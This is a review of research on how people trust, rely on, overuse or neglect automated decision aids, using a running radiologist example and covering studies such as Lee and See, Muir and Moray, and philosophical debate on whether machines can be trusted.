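# Trust, confidence, distrust and complacency in people's use of automated decision aids

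## Decision aids and the terms used to study their users

A decision aid is a system that gives a person an alarm, a classification, a score or a recommendation but leaves the final decision to that person. Examples include a cockpit warning, software that ranks job applicants, and a chatbot used for advice. An autopilot that flies the aircraft by itself is not a decision aid, although much of what researchers know about the users of decision aids comes from work on autopilots and other automation that acts on its own.

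Researchers and accident investigators often say that people who work with decision aids trust them, have confidence in them, distrust them or have grown complacent about them. These descriptions overlap in everyday speech, but it can matter a good deal which one is right. If doctors keep accepting an aid's wrong answers because they overestimate its accuracy, showing them its error rate might help, but it probably won't help if they accept those answers because they have only ninety seconds per patient.

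An invented example, with invented figures, illustrates most of the distinctions that follow. A radiologist reads lung scans with an aid that circles every region it classes as a possible tumour and may print a probability next to the circle. She sees the scan and the circles together, looks for as long as she likes, and signs the report. The aid can fail by circling a harmless shadow or by leaving a tumour unmarked, and in either case she may or may not go along with it.

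### Constructs and their measures

The signed report doesn't show how much the radiologist trusts the aid. Trust is a construct, a psychological quantity that nobody can observe directly and that researchers must infer from answers or behaviour. Researchers operationalise a construct by choosing a concrete procedure whose result will stand for it. They might ask the radiologist to rate her trust from 1 to 7, count the circles she accepts, or time how quickly she accepts them. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) surveyed 83 papers and found 24 uses of a single question, 18 papers that counted how often participants followed the system, and 2 that timed their acceptance. These three measures may not rank the same people in the same order.

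A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results. The same person, if nothing has changed, gets about the same score next week, and questions meant to capture one thing receive similar answers. A measure is valid if it captures the construct in its name. Suppose the hospital writes a five-question "trust scale" about whether the circles are easy to see, the menus quick and the colours pleasant. A radiologist who likes the software will score high on all five questions, and high again a month later. The scale is reliable, yet it may reveal nothing about whether she expects the aid to help her when a missed tumour would harm a patient. Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic for consistency among questions, would probably look excellent. Vereschak and colleagues warn that alpha reported alone gives little insight into a questionnaire, and they found that only 14 of 34 papers reported psychometric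 statistics of any kind. (Human factors researchers also speak of the reliability of an aid, by which they mean how often it is right. That is a separate matter from the reliability of a measure.)

Trust scales are hard to validate because trust cannot be observed directly. The classic treatment of this problem is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). It grew out of the work of an American Psychological Association committee, which considered from 1950 to 1954 what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. The committee distinguished four types of validity, of which construct validity was the new one. The blog post *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) notes that construct validity matters whenever a test is interpreted as a measure of a quality that has no operational definition. Smith's *On construct validity*, drawing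 on the 1955 article, adds that validating such a test also means testing a theory. For example, a theory of trust might predict that a radiologist's trust score will fall after she learns that the aid missed several tumours, but will hold steady when a designer changes the aid's colours. If either prediction fails, the scale may be bad or the theory may be wrong, and one failed prediction is not enough to determine which.

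### From belief to behaviour

Some researchers define trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and a few as the risky behaviour itself. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) sorted these definitions using a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour.

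The radiologist, for example, might believe that the aid found nine in ten tumours in a trial and that it does badly on scarred lungs. From these beliefs she forms an attitude, an evaluation with some feeling in it, that the aid will help her find tumours. This attitude inclines her to form an intention, such as to look first at the areas the aid has circled. When she has forty scans waiting, she may or may not act on that intention.

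Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Their definition of trust, which this report uses by default, is the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust guides reliance without fully determining it. They separate the two because many other things also affect behaviour, including workload and operators' confidence in their own skill. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. A researcher who defined trust as the behaviour would have to record a loss of trust in both cases.

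Reported trust and actual use can differ in either direction. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, cite users who reported high trust but chose manual control, and users who reported low trust but relied on poor automation, particularly under heavy workload. They conclude that a given level of trust does not correspond to a particular way of using the system. Social pressure can also cause use to differ from trust. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (2021), a review of the broader psychological research, lists subjective norms and perceived control alongside attitudes among the antecedents of behaviour. If the hospital required a written justification for every circle the radiologist dismissed, she would very likely dismiss fewer of them, even if her opinion of the aid stayed the same.

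The chain helps keep the terms apart, but it is less reliable as an account of people's mental processes. The approach that Ajzen and Fishbein founded starts from one specific behaviour and looks for the beliefs and attitudes about it. Trust in an aid is broader than an attitude towards accepting this circle on this scan, so general trust is probably only loosely related to single decisions. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* also describes a second line of research, on attitudes that come to mind automatically and bias how people process information. A radiologist on her thirtieth scan of the day may be influenced by her trust in the aid without forming an intention.

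Some studies deliberately measure whether people intend to rely on an aid. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a graphical dashboard with a conversational interface built on a large language model, for industrial tasks. Only the conversational interface used AI, so the researchers could not count accepted AI recommendations in both conditions and asked about intended reliance instead. This is a sensible solution, but it leaves out whatever happens between forming an intention and using the aid at work.

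### Misuse and disuse

People can rely on an aid too much or too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called these errors misuse and disuse, and most later work has kept the terms. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. They added a third term, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is that operators in some paper mills rejected the automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

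Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, which become more likely when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 scans show a tumour, and that the aid circles something in 9 of those 10 and in 99 of the 990 healthy scans. Only about one circled scan in twelve then contains a tumour. A radiologist who sees eleven false circles for every true one may well start to skim them. Yet a circled scan is more than seventy times as likely to contain a tumour as an uncircled one (9 in 108 against 1 in 892), so a radiologist who skims the circles would be neglecting useful information.

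Whether behaviour counts as misuse or disuse depends on a standard. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) takes its standard from rational choice, under which a person should rely on the aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses, and should ignore it otherwise. Dzindolet and colleagues also measured misuse and disuse in an experiment. Participants saw about 200 slides of terrain for roughly three quarters of a second each, and about half of the slides contained a camouflaged soldier. After each slide, an aid displayed "present" or "absent", and the participant then decided whether a soldier had been there. The aid was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. The researchers measured misuse as the probability that the participant erred when the aid had erred, and disuse as the probability that the participant erred when the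 aid was correct. Misuse was .27 and disuse was .13, and misuse was higher than disuse at all three levels of accuracy.

In related experiments, the same research group showed participants the aid's answer only after they had committed to their own. At the end, participants chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons based on their own answers or the aid's on ten randomly chosen trials. Of those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81 per cent still chose their own answers. In one of the experiments, nearly a quarter of participants justified this choice by writing that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

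Dzindolet and colleagues infer that seeing the aid's answer first leads to misuse through automation bias (the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for information), and that disuse appears when the answer comes afterwards. This may be right, but the two sets of experiments also differ in what they measure, since one scores errors slide by slide and the other records a single choice about payment.

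The slide-by-slide measure can also conflict with the rational standard. Someone who copied every answer from the 90 per cent accurate aid would err on a tenth of the slides, possibly far fewer than they would alone, but would get the worst possible misuse score because they would be wrong every time the aid was. A person and the aid can also both miss a well-hidden soldier, so a shared error does not prove that the aid caused the person's mistake, and the misuse score alone does not establish overreliance.

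### From control rooms to AI advice

The study of operators' trust developed in process control and aviation in the 1980s, when automation had taken over much routine work and left people to supervise it. Sheridan had already suggested in 1975 that trust might mediate people's relationships with automation as it does their relationships with each other. In 1981 Wiener described complacency as a state with "a low index of suspicion", and in 1987 Muir based a theory of trust in machines on theories of trust between people. In the early 1990s Lee and Moray tested some of Muir's ideas on a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, which participants ran for two hours a day over three days. Participants could operate each of three subsystems manually or automatically, and one subsystem failed from time to time. Muir had expected trust to drop sharply after a failure and recover slowly, but,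 according to Dzindolet and colleagues, participants rarely switched a subsystem between manual and automatic control within a session, even after it failed.

Computer scientists later studied the same questions for AI advice, mostly with different kinds of participants. In 49 of the 83 papers that Vereschak and colleagues surveyed, participants had no prior experience of either the system or the task. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, most of them published between 2023 and 2025, and 20 of the 22 used novices. The kind of advice has also changed. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies how people choose among AI advisers on personal and moral questions, which may have no single correct answer. The terms "misuse" and "disuse" are hard to apply to such questions because both assume that someone can tell when the aid was wrong.

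### "Reliance" and "compliance"

Several research communities study decision aids, and their vocabulary has not settled. Only 22 of the 83 papers in Vereschak and colleagues' survey defined trust, and they used 11 different definitions. The terms for behaviour are even less consistent. In section 4.3 of the survey, reliance is the decision to follow a recommendation and compliance is the decision to ask for one. Section 8.2 reverses the terms, measuring compliance by how often participants follow recommendations and reliance by how often they ask for them.

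Alarm researchers use "reliance" in a different sense. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system, compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) and reliance (not acting while it is silent). An earlier experiment with a binary warning indicator, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, presented the two as possible dimensions of users' trust, whereas Drnec and colleagues treat both as observable behaviour that implies no particular psychological cause.

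| Source | "Reliance" | "Compliance" |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and See | Behaviour that trust helps to guide, such as engaging the automation | Not part of their scheme |
| Meyer | Taking no action while the alarm is silent | Acting when the alarm sounds |
| Vereschak and colleagues, section 4.3 | Following a recommendation | Asking for a recommendation |
| Vereschak and colleagues, section 8.2 | Asking for a recommendation | Following a recommendation |

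A report that radiologists' reliance on the aid had risen could therefore mean that they accepted more circles, opened the aid more often, or spent less time on scans without circles. A hospital would worry about each of these changes for a different reason.

In this report, reliance means letting the system's output determine what one does. Adherence means that the final decision matches the recommendation, whatever the reason. If the radiologist had already found the tumour before the circle appeared, her report adheres to the aid, but she has not relied on it. Compliance has the same meaning as in alarm research, so she complies when she orders a further test on a circled region. This report calls Meyer's other response reliance on silence, as when she passes quickly over a lung with no circle in it. It uses "asking" to mean requesting a recommendation.

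## What trust in a decision aid consists of

### Willingness or attitude

When Lee and See reviewed the research, the most widely used definition of trust came from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who wrote about trust between people. They defined it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The truster expects the other party to do something that matters to the truster, and is willing to depend on this even without being able to monitor or control them. Lee and See kept the expectation and the vulnerability but defined trust as an attitude rather than a willingness.

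A person who trusts an aid on one definition usually trusts it on the other too. An exception would be a radiologist who thinks the aid could help her find tumours but refuses on principle to let any software influence her reports. She has the attitude but not the willingness, so she trusts the aid only in Lee and See's sense. A case of willingness without the attitude is hard to construct, because Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's willingness must be based on a favourable expectation. If she relied on the aid because she was behind schedule, but expected it to do badly, she wouldn't trust it on either definition.

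The condition about monitoring is hard to apply to decision aids. Unlike a passenger, who can't inspect a pilot's work, the radiologist has the scan in front of her and can check every circle. If she accepts a circle only after checking it, she is barely making herself vulnerable to the aid, even if she believes it helps her.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, observe that researchers on automation commonly call trust an attitude, while researchers on trust between people prefer "willingness". They think the difference probably comes from theories of technology acceptance. Lee and See treat willingness as an intention, which is one step closer to behaviour than an attitude. They define trust as an attitude, so more can intervene between trust and anything a researcher can observe.

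### Vulnerability, positive expectations and attitude

Vereschak and colleagues compared the 11 definitions of trust in their survey. All of them describe an attitude, eight include positive expectations, and only three include vulnerability. More than half of the 22 papers that defined trust used one of those three, however, because ten papers used Lee and See's. The bigger problem is that 61 papers did not define trust. Vereschak and colleagues seem to use "attitude" loosely, to mean any state of mind as opposed to a behaviour, since they count Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's willingness as an attitude.

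A medical case illustrates the three elements. A doctor proposes a treatment to a patient with a serious illness. The treatment may fail or cause severe side effects, so the patient is vulnerable whether or not they know the odds (a 30 per cent chance of full recovery, say). The patient trusts the doctor's proposal if they expect it to help and feel favourably about it, whether or not they take the treatment.

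Suppose now that the illness is mild, the treatment is harmless, and the patient accepts it without considering any alternative. The patient is no longer vulnerable, and Vereschak and colleagues call this confidence, which they treat as separate from trust.

On this account, a seriously ill patient who takes the treatment without positive expectations again shows no trust, and the suggested word is "distrust". That word seems too strong for some patients. Someone who has never met the doctor may have no expectation in either direction, which is different from expecting harm.

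People can act as if they trust someone without having the attitude of trust. A patient who doesn't trust the doctor takes the pills because no other treatment exists, and an observer could mistake this for trust. The observer could also wrongly conclude that trust is missing when a patient trusts the doctor but can't afford the treatment.

Vereschak and colleagues also distinguish trust from perceived trustworthiness. A person can judge a doctor trustworthy because of her diplomas or a friend's recommendation without becoming her patient, and so without taking any risk.

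Vulnerability depends on the situation rather than the person's expectations and attitudes, so an experimenter has to create it. The radiologist could miss a tumour, which would be terrible for her patient and serious for her. A student who labels scans in a laboratory for a fixed fee has almost nothing to lose, and her answers to a trust questionnaire may reflect little more than a guess about the aid's accuracy. Vereschak and colleagues therefore advise researchers to give participants something to lose.

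### The bases of trust

In 1992 Lee and Moray named performance, process and purpose as three grounds for a positive expectation of automation. Lee and See matched these to the qualities that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman thought people look for in each other.

| Basis | What it concerns | Counterpart between people | What the radiologist might believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the aid does, and how reliably | Ability | It marked nine in ten tumours last year |
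| Process | How the aid works, and whether its method suits the situation | Integrity | It compares shape and density, which is sensible for lungs |
| Purpose | Why designers built the aid, and whether this use is what they intended | Benevolence | Its makers designed it for screening adults |

The match is poorest for purpose. Software has no goodwill towards anyone, so Lee and See attribute the intentions to its designers. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can trust a machine. Barber, a writer on trust whom Lee and See cite, had already distinguished expecting someone to perform a role competently from expecting them to put others' interests above their own. The radiologist can expect the aid to perform competently, but if she expects anyone to put her patients first, it must be the company that sells the aid.

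People also infer one basis from another. A long run of correct circles suggests that the method is sound, and a clear statement of purpose gives users some reason to expect good performance before they have seen any. Lee and See argue that trust tends to be fragile if it has only one basis and robust if it has several. If the radiologist knows only that the aid has done well, one bad week removes her only reason for trusting it. If she also understands the method, she may be able to trace the bad week to a faulty scanner and keep trusting the aid with other scanners.

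### How people come to trust

Lee and See describe three routes from information to trust. On the analytic route, the radiologist would count the aid's hits and misses and work out what to expect. Few people do this for every device they use. On the analogical route, she would judge the aid by its category or reputation, such as whether the hospital approved it, its maker also makes a scanner she likes, or a colleague speaks well of it. Lee and See cite an experiment in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect.

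On the affective route, trust comes from feeling. A boiler operator whom Zuboff interviewed in the 1980s used to judge the fire by its colour and the boiler by its sound, and felt uncomfortable once a computer system took him away from them. Lee and See regard trust as ultimately an affective response, and believe that feeling influences analysis more than the reverse. Much of their evidence comes from research on decisions in general. In one gambling task, healthy participants showed a bodily response to risky choices, and began to avoid them, before they could say which choices were risky. This makes it plausible that a radiologist could grow wary of an aid before she can explain why, but the task didn't test trust in machines.

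Hoff and Bashir (2015) sorted the influences on trust differently, into dispositional, situational and learned layers. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) summarise the scheme in *Understanding Is Key*. Dispositional trust depends on the person's personality, background and attitudes. Situational trust depends on the task and its setting, including complexity and workload. Learned trust depends on the automation itself, including its reliability, behaviour and transparency. Two radiologists might therefore trust a new aid differently the first morning they use it, and either might trust it more in a quiet clinic than on a busy night shift.

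Disposition appears to matter most at the beginning, when people have little else to base their trust on, but Balfe and colleagues cite earlier research in which the people most inclined to trust automation lost the most trust when it later failed. The order of events also affects trust. In research that Lee and See report, trust was more resilient when reliability began high and fell than when it began low and rose. If a hospital introduces a poor early version of an aid, its staff may therefore remain wary long after the supplier has improved it.

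### Calibration, resolution and specificity

High or low trust can be right, depending on what the automation can do. Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and the automation's capability "calibration". Overtrust is trust that exceeds this capability. They call trust that falls short of it "distrust", but "undertrust" is clearer, since someone may expect too little of an aid without expecting it to do harm.

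Resolution is the degree to which trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a hospital has separate aids for lung, breast and bone scans, and two radiologists, Anna and Ben, estimate how often each aid is right.

| | Lung aid | Breast aid | Bone aid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 95% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Anna's estimate | 95% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Ben's estimate | 82% | 80% | 78% | 80% |

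Ben's estimates differ by only 4 points across aids whose accuracy differs by 30. He undertrusts the lung aid by 13 points and overtrusts the bone aid by 13, so the errors cancel out and he looks as perfectly calibrated as Anna when only the averages are compared. If both radiologists are right 75 per cent of the time without help, and each follows whichever source they expect to be right more often, Anna will follow the lung and breast aids and read bone scans herself. Ben will follow all three aids and get ten more bone scans in every hundred wrong than if he had worked alone.

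The example treats trust as an estimate of accuracy, which simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out most of what the definitions include. It also puts trust and capability on the same scale. If Ben had rated his trust as 5 out of 7, we could not tell whether that was too much for an aid with 80 per cent accuracy. A researcher can still use such ratings to test resolution, by checking whether they rise and fall with the aid's accuracy.

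Functional specificity is the degree to which a person trusts each part of an aid separately. When it is high, a radiologist might trust the lung aid's circles but not the probabilities printed beside them, and when it is low, she has one level of trust for the whole product. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in the aid's capability from one moment or situation to the next, such as a fall in accuracy after a software update.

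Lee and See report that Lee and Moray tried to measure how quickly trust changes and found that a fault's effect on trust is greatest immediately, then fades exponentially. If a fault lowers trust by *D* points, the loss remaining after time *t* is *D* × e^(−*t*/τ), where the time constant τ describes how slowly the person's trust adjusts. With a loss of 20 points and a time constant of two days, about 7 points would remain after two days and about 3 after four. The time-series model accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation. Lee and See link a short time constant with high temporal specificity. Quick adjustment is useful when an aid has really changed, but a radiologist whose trust swung with every wrong circle would be reacting mostly to chance.

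### Muir and Moray's pump experiments

In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) tested how far theories of trust between people apply to machines. In two experiments, operators supervised a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could leave a pump on automatic or control it by hand, and they rated their trust in it. The pumps varied in both their control and their display, so an operator could have reason to trust one function of a pump but not the other.

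The operators' trust rested mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced it significantly, even an error that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. This may have been reasonable. If the radiologist sees the aid circle a rib on a healthy scan, she can safely dismiss the circle, but she has learned something about how the aid works, and its next error may be harder to spot. We can't tell from a fall in ratings whether the operators lowered their trust by more than the errors justified.

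The operators' distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems. Their trust was thus fairly specific, though only down to the level of the component. If radiologists behave the same way and see a single product on the screen, a run of badly wrong probabilities could damage their trust in the circles, even if separate software produces the circles.

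Operators' trust in the automation correlated strongly with their use of it, and when they distrusted it they worked by hand. They also monitored it less the more they trusted it. The correlation with use doesn't show whether trust led to use or use led to trust. Lee and See describe a loop in which people use what they trust, see it work and come to trust it more, whereas if nobody switches on an automatic controller, nobody sees it work. The loop is probably weaker for decision aids. The radiologist sees the aid's circles whether or not she relies on them, so even a sceptic can discover that they are usually right.

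Muir expected operators' trust in a machine to rest first on its predictability, then on its dependability, and finally on faith, much as trust develops in close relationships. She and Moray found the reverse order, with faith first. Lee and See's explanation is that the operators had read what the automation was for before they saw it do anything, so their early trust could rest on its purpose.

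Later studies have given the reverse order little support. For *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee reprogrammed the pasteuriser and repeated the procedure with 12 male students, then later ran the task again with engineering students. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. FORRT's entry for *Trust in automation. Part II* in an atlas of replications records one attempt, which failed. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports a further replication carried out in response to that failure.

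The disagreement extends beyond the order. Jieun Lee also found that failures had relatively small effects on trust in the process control task, which is hard to reconcile with the sharp reaction to harmless errors in 1996. Her result about dependability may be partly due to wording. Questionnaires often measure dependability by asking whether people can count on a system to do its job, which is so similar to asking whether they trust it that a high correlation would be unsurprising.

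### Rail signallers

Balfe and colleagues studied whether such laboratory results hold for experts at work. They chose British signallers who supervised Automated Route Setting (ARS), a system that sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late train should go first. ARS acts by itself, so it isn't a decision aid, but signallers can block it on a section of track or set a route before it does. The researchers observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four control centres, all with at least five years' experience with the system. They watched each one for 90 minutes and recorded every five seconds what the signaller was doing. The signallers then rated 19 statements, among them "I understand how ARS works" and "I trust ARS".

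Traffic and layout differ between workstations, so Balfe and colleagues compared each signaller only with others at the same workstation, and sorted them into groups with low, medium and high levels of each activity. After exclusions, 19 signallers remained. Those who intervened little reported more trust in the system than those who intervened a lot. They were also more likely to agree that they understood how the system works and why it makes its decisions, that it gives explicit information about what it will do next, and that they could rely on it to function. The groups did not differ clearly on any of the three statements about competence. They differed most on understanding, and the researchers suggest that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems.

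This finding need not contradict Muir and Moray's. In their pasteuriser study, the automation's competence varied, and trust varied with it. The signallers, however, gave nearly the same answers about their system's competence. They universally agreed that it performs well in normal conditions and strongly disagreed that it performs well during disruption. Such uniform answers can't explain why some signallers intervene more than others, even if competence was essential to all the signallers' trust.

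The result is also statistically fragile. Testing 19 statements against three activities gives 57 comparisons, of which about three would reach the usual significance threshold by chance. Balfe and colleagues report nine that did, from groups of five to eight people. They observed one signaller twice, at the same workstation and with trains running smoothly on both days, and the signaller intervened far more on one day than on the other, so a single 90-minute visit may not reveal a person's habits. The signallers also rated their own understanding of the system, which nobody tested, and someone who rarely needs to intervene might well conclude that he understands it.

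Reported trust and understanding did not differ between signallers who monitored a lot and those who monitored little, although higher trust had gone with less monitoring in the pasteuriser study. One possible explanation is that signallers may keep watch as a professional routine, whatever they think of the system; none left the desk for as long as three minutes. Another is that the measure was rough. The observer recorded monitoring only when a signaller was doing nothing else, and sometimes couldn't tell whether a signaller leaning back with his hands behind his head was looking at the screens.

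### One construct or several

Trust could be a single construct even though it has three bases, three routes and three layers. A voter may like a candidate for six different reasons and still have one attitude to her. Similarly, performance, process and purpose could be three grounds for one attitude, and the routes and layers could describe how that attitude forms. This reading fits Lee and See's definition.

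However, the grounds for trust respond to different events. When Lee and Moray had operators rate performance, process and purpose separately, changes in the plant's performance mainly affected the performance ratings, while a fault affected the process ratings most. A single overall rating would not have shown this difference.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, used surveys in China and the United States to study what trust in generative AI consists of. They asked 1,546 people to respond to 72 statements about generative AI, mostly from existing scales of trust in technology and in people, with a few from interviews. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together, to develop the Human-AI Trust Scale, which has 22 statements in four groups. The answers of 1,426 further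 respondents fitted the same structure well.

The four groups, or factors, are competence trust ("The AI is reliable"), affective trust ("AI is my close friend"), benevolence and integrity (such as believing the AI would keep a confidence), and perceived risk ("The AI is deceptive"). They are distinct but far from independent. The first factor extracted accounted for 41 per cent of the variance in the answers, and the other three together added about 15 per cent. Correlations between pairs ranged in size from .27 to .66. Someone who rates an AI as competent will probably also credit it with good intentions, but a fair number of people won't.

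Sun and colleagues grouped respondents by their pattern of answers. More than half (53.7 per cent) scored high on every kind of trust and low on perceived risk, so a single score would lose little information about them. Another 6 per cent thought AI competent but felt no closeness to it. A further 3.7 per cent scored high on all three kinds of trust and also on perceived risk, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence that trust and distrust are separate constructs. At least some of these answers can be explained more simply. One of the risk statements is "It is risky to interact with AI", and on both Lee and See's definition of trust and Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's, a person who trusts is at risk. A respondent can therefore trust AI and agree with that statement without contradiction.

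Factor analysis can also find only what the questions cover. The researchers drew some of their statements from a scale of emotional trust between people, so a factor for affective trust was likely to appear. Several of its items, such as "I like using AI for chatting to relax", concern enjoyment or companionship and probably do not measure trust in the sense of expecting help when something is at stake. The factor also differs from Lee and See's affective route, by which a radiologist, for example, may come to trust an aid partly through feeling without regarding it as a friend.

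The respondents were describing generative AI in general, not its use in a particular decision, so the four factors may not apply to an aid that circles shadows on a scan, where friendship and confiding hardly arise. Even for chatbots, the total score needs careful interpretation, because a user who finds a chatbot warm but unreliable can get the same total as one who finds it cold but accurate. A hospital that wanted to know whether its staff overestimate what a chatbot can do would need their scores on the competence factor, which the total would mostly obscure.

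## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Some statements in Sun and colleagues' scale describe AI as having good intentions. Many philosophers would object that software has no intentions, so nobody can properly trust it. If they are right, researchers on trust in automation have been studying something other than trust.

### The argument from betrayal

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in 1986. To rely on something, in her sense, is to depend on it, which is broader than what human factors researchers mean by reliance. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* illustrates the distinction with a lecturer who notices that a colleague walks past the door every day at five to twelve and starts using this as the signal to leave for class. If the colleague doesn't appear one day, the lecturer may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint.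 If the colleague had promised to knock and then didn't, the lecturer could reasonably feel betrayed. Baier took the possibility of betrayal as a sign of trust.

Baier also thought that to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor purely for her professionalism, and most later philosophers have replaced goodwill with something else. For Karen Jones, trustworthy people treat the fact that others are counting on them as a reason to act. For Katherine Hawley, to trust someone is to believe that they have made a commitment and to rely on them to keep it. All of these accounts restrict trust to agents, and they support an argument about decision aids:

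1. Trust differs from mere reliance because a breach of trust warrants a sense of betrayal, whereas a failure of mere reliance warrants only disappointment.
2. Only something that has a will, or that can make a commitment, can betray anyone.
3. A decision aid has no will and can't make commitments.
4. People can therefore rely on a decision aid but can't trust it.

The word "warrants" is important in the first premise. A man who calls his computer a traitor may really feel betrayed, but the argument is about whether that feeling is appropriate. The conclusion is therefore best read as the claim that trust in a decision aid is always misplaced. It leaves open whether people do trust these aids.

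Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, directs this argument at the European Commission's expert group on AI, which wanted the technology itself, as well as its makers, to be trustworthy. He considers three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do what one needs, whatever their motive. On the affective account, they must also act out of goodwill towards the truster. On the normative account, they must also have a commitment to the truster, rather than goodwill, and deserve blame if they fail. All three require the truster to be vulnerable and to have confidence in the other party's competence, conditions that Ryan grants AI can satisfy. But AI feels nothing for its users and can't bear responsibility, so it satisfies only the rational account, which he classes as a form of reliance.

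He supports this last step with Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and depend on it, but he couldn't betray them because they never trusted him. Lee and See's definition of trust, however, requires an expectation of help and a state of vulnerability. The employees have both, so by that definition they do seem to trust him. A defender of Lee and See could accept this and reply that their trust rests only on the threat of sanctions and should end if the threat does. This explains why they should be wary of him, but it leaves out the moral difference between him and a decent employer.

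Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, reaches the same conclusion as Ryan about diagnostic systems. If a system's wrong diagnosis led to an avoidable death, people would blame its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital, and blaming the system itself would be misguided. He sees little threat to patients' trust if doctors use AI as they use a stethoscope, because the patient still trusts the doctor who interprets the output. He worries that doctors will have to defer to systems more accurate than they are. The radiologist with the lung aid signs the report herself, so on this view her patients can trust her even though she can only rely on the aid.

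The third premise is hard to deny for software that circles shadows on scans. Tavani imagined a harder case, in which a robot chauffeur refuses to run a red light while he is rushing his wife to hospital. He would feel let down, but he concedes that accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair, since its programming left it no choice. The premise may not hold for every possible machine. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* records, Jones wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". A system might meet her condition if it could understand a promise and choose to break it, but not merely by finding more tumours.

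### Ropes, phones and the ground

Nguyen challenges the second premise. Climbers talk of trusting a rope, and survivors of an earthquake have written that the ground betrayed them. For Nguyen, trusting something to do a job means having an unquestioning attitude towards whether it will do it. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that the thing will work and to deflect questions about that disposition. Strong evidence can still overcome both dispositions. A novice halfway up a wall depends on the rope for her life but keeps worrying about it, so she relies on it without trusting it. An experienced climber has stopped thinking about the rope and can concentrate on the climb.

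Nguyen argues that people feel betrayed by things they have built into their own thinking and action. Someone whose memory starts to fail may feel betrayed by it, although memory has no will and has promised nothing. A driver may feel something similar when the steering fails, whereas a collapsed bookshelf is only annoying. People can also be furious with payroll staff who neglect their commitments without feeling betrayed by them. If these examples are right, the sense of betrayal depends more on how closely someone has integrated a thing into their own activity than on whether the thing has a will.

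This doesn't refute Ryan's whole argument. Nguyen doesn't claim that a rope deserves moral criticism, and presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside others that require an agent. Ryan could accept this and maintain that only the forms requiring an agent matter morally, but his argument would then show only that those forms of trust are misplaced in a decision aid.

Other philosophers argue that people can trust objects. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t*, argues that people do trust inanimate things, though according to the title they shouldn't. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, rejects the idea that trust is reliance with something added, such as goodwill or a commitment. She describes trust as a primitive stance towards objects and one's own senses as well as other people.

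Having a good opinion of something is also different from taking the unquestioning attitude toward it. After a head-on collision, Nguyen thought no worse of other drivers in general and depended on them as much as before, but could no longer drive without suspicion. Similarly, a radiologist might believe that an aid is right 95 per cent of the time and still examine every circle. She may well trust it by Lee and See's definition, but she doesn't by Nguyen's. If she stopped questioning the aid, an accident investigator might call her complacent.

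### The people behind the aid

Perhaps people who say they trust a tool really trust its makers. Sanford Goldberg suggests that someone who feels betrayed by a designed object is holding its designers to account. Ryan similarly holds that users of the auction site eBay trust the company to protect them from fraud but only rely on its website and algorithms. This reply keeps the second premise and explains why talk of trusting a tool seems natural. It fits the case of a radiologist who feels betrayed on learning that the supplier hid the aid's poor results.

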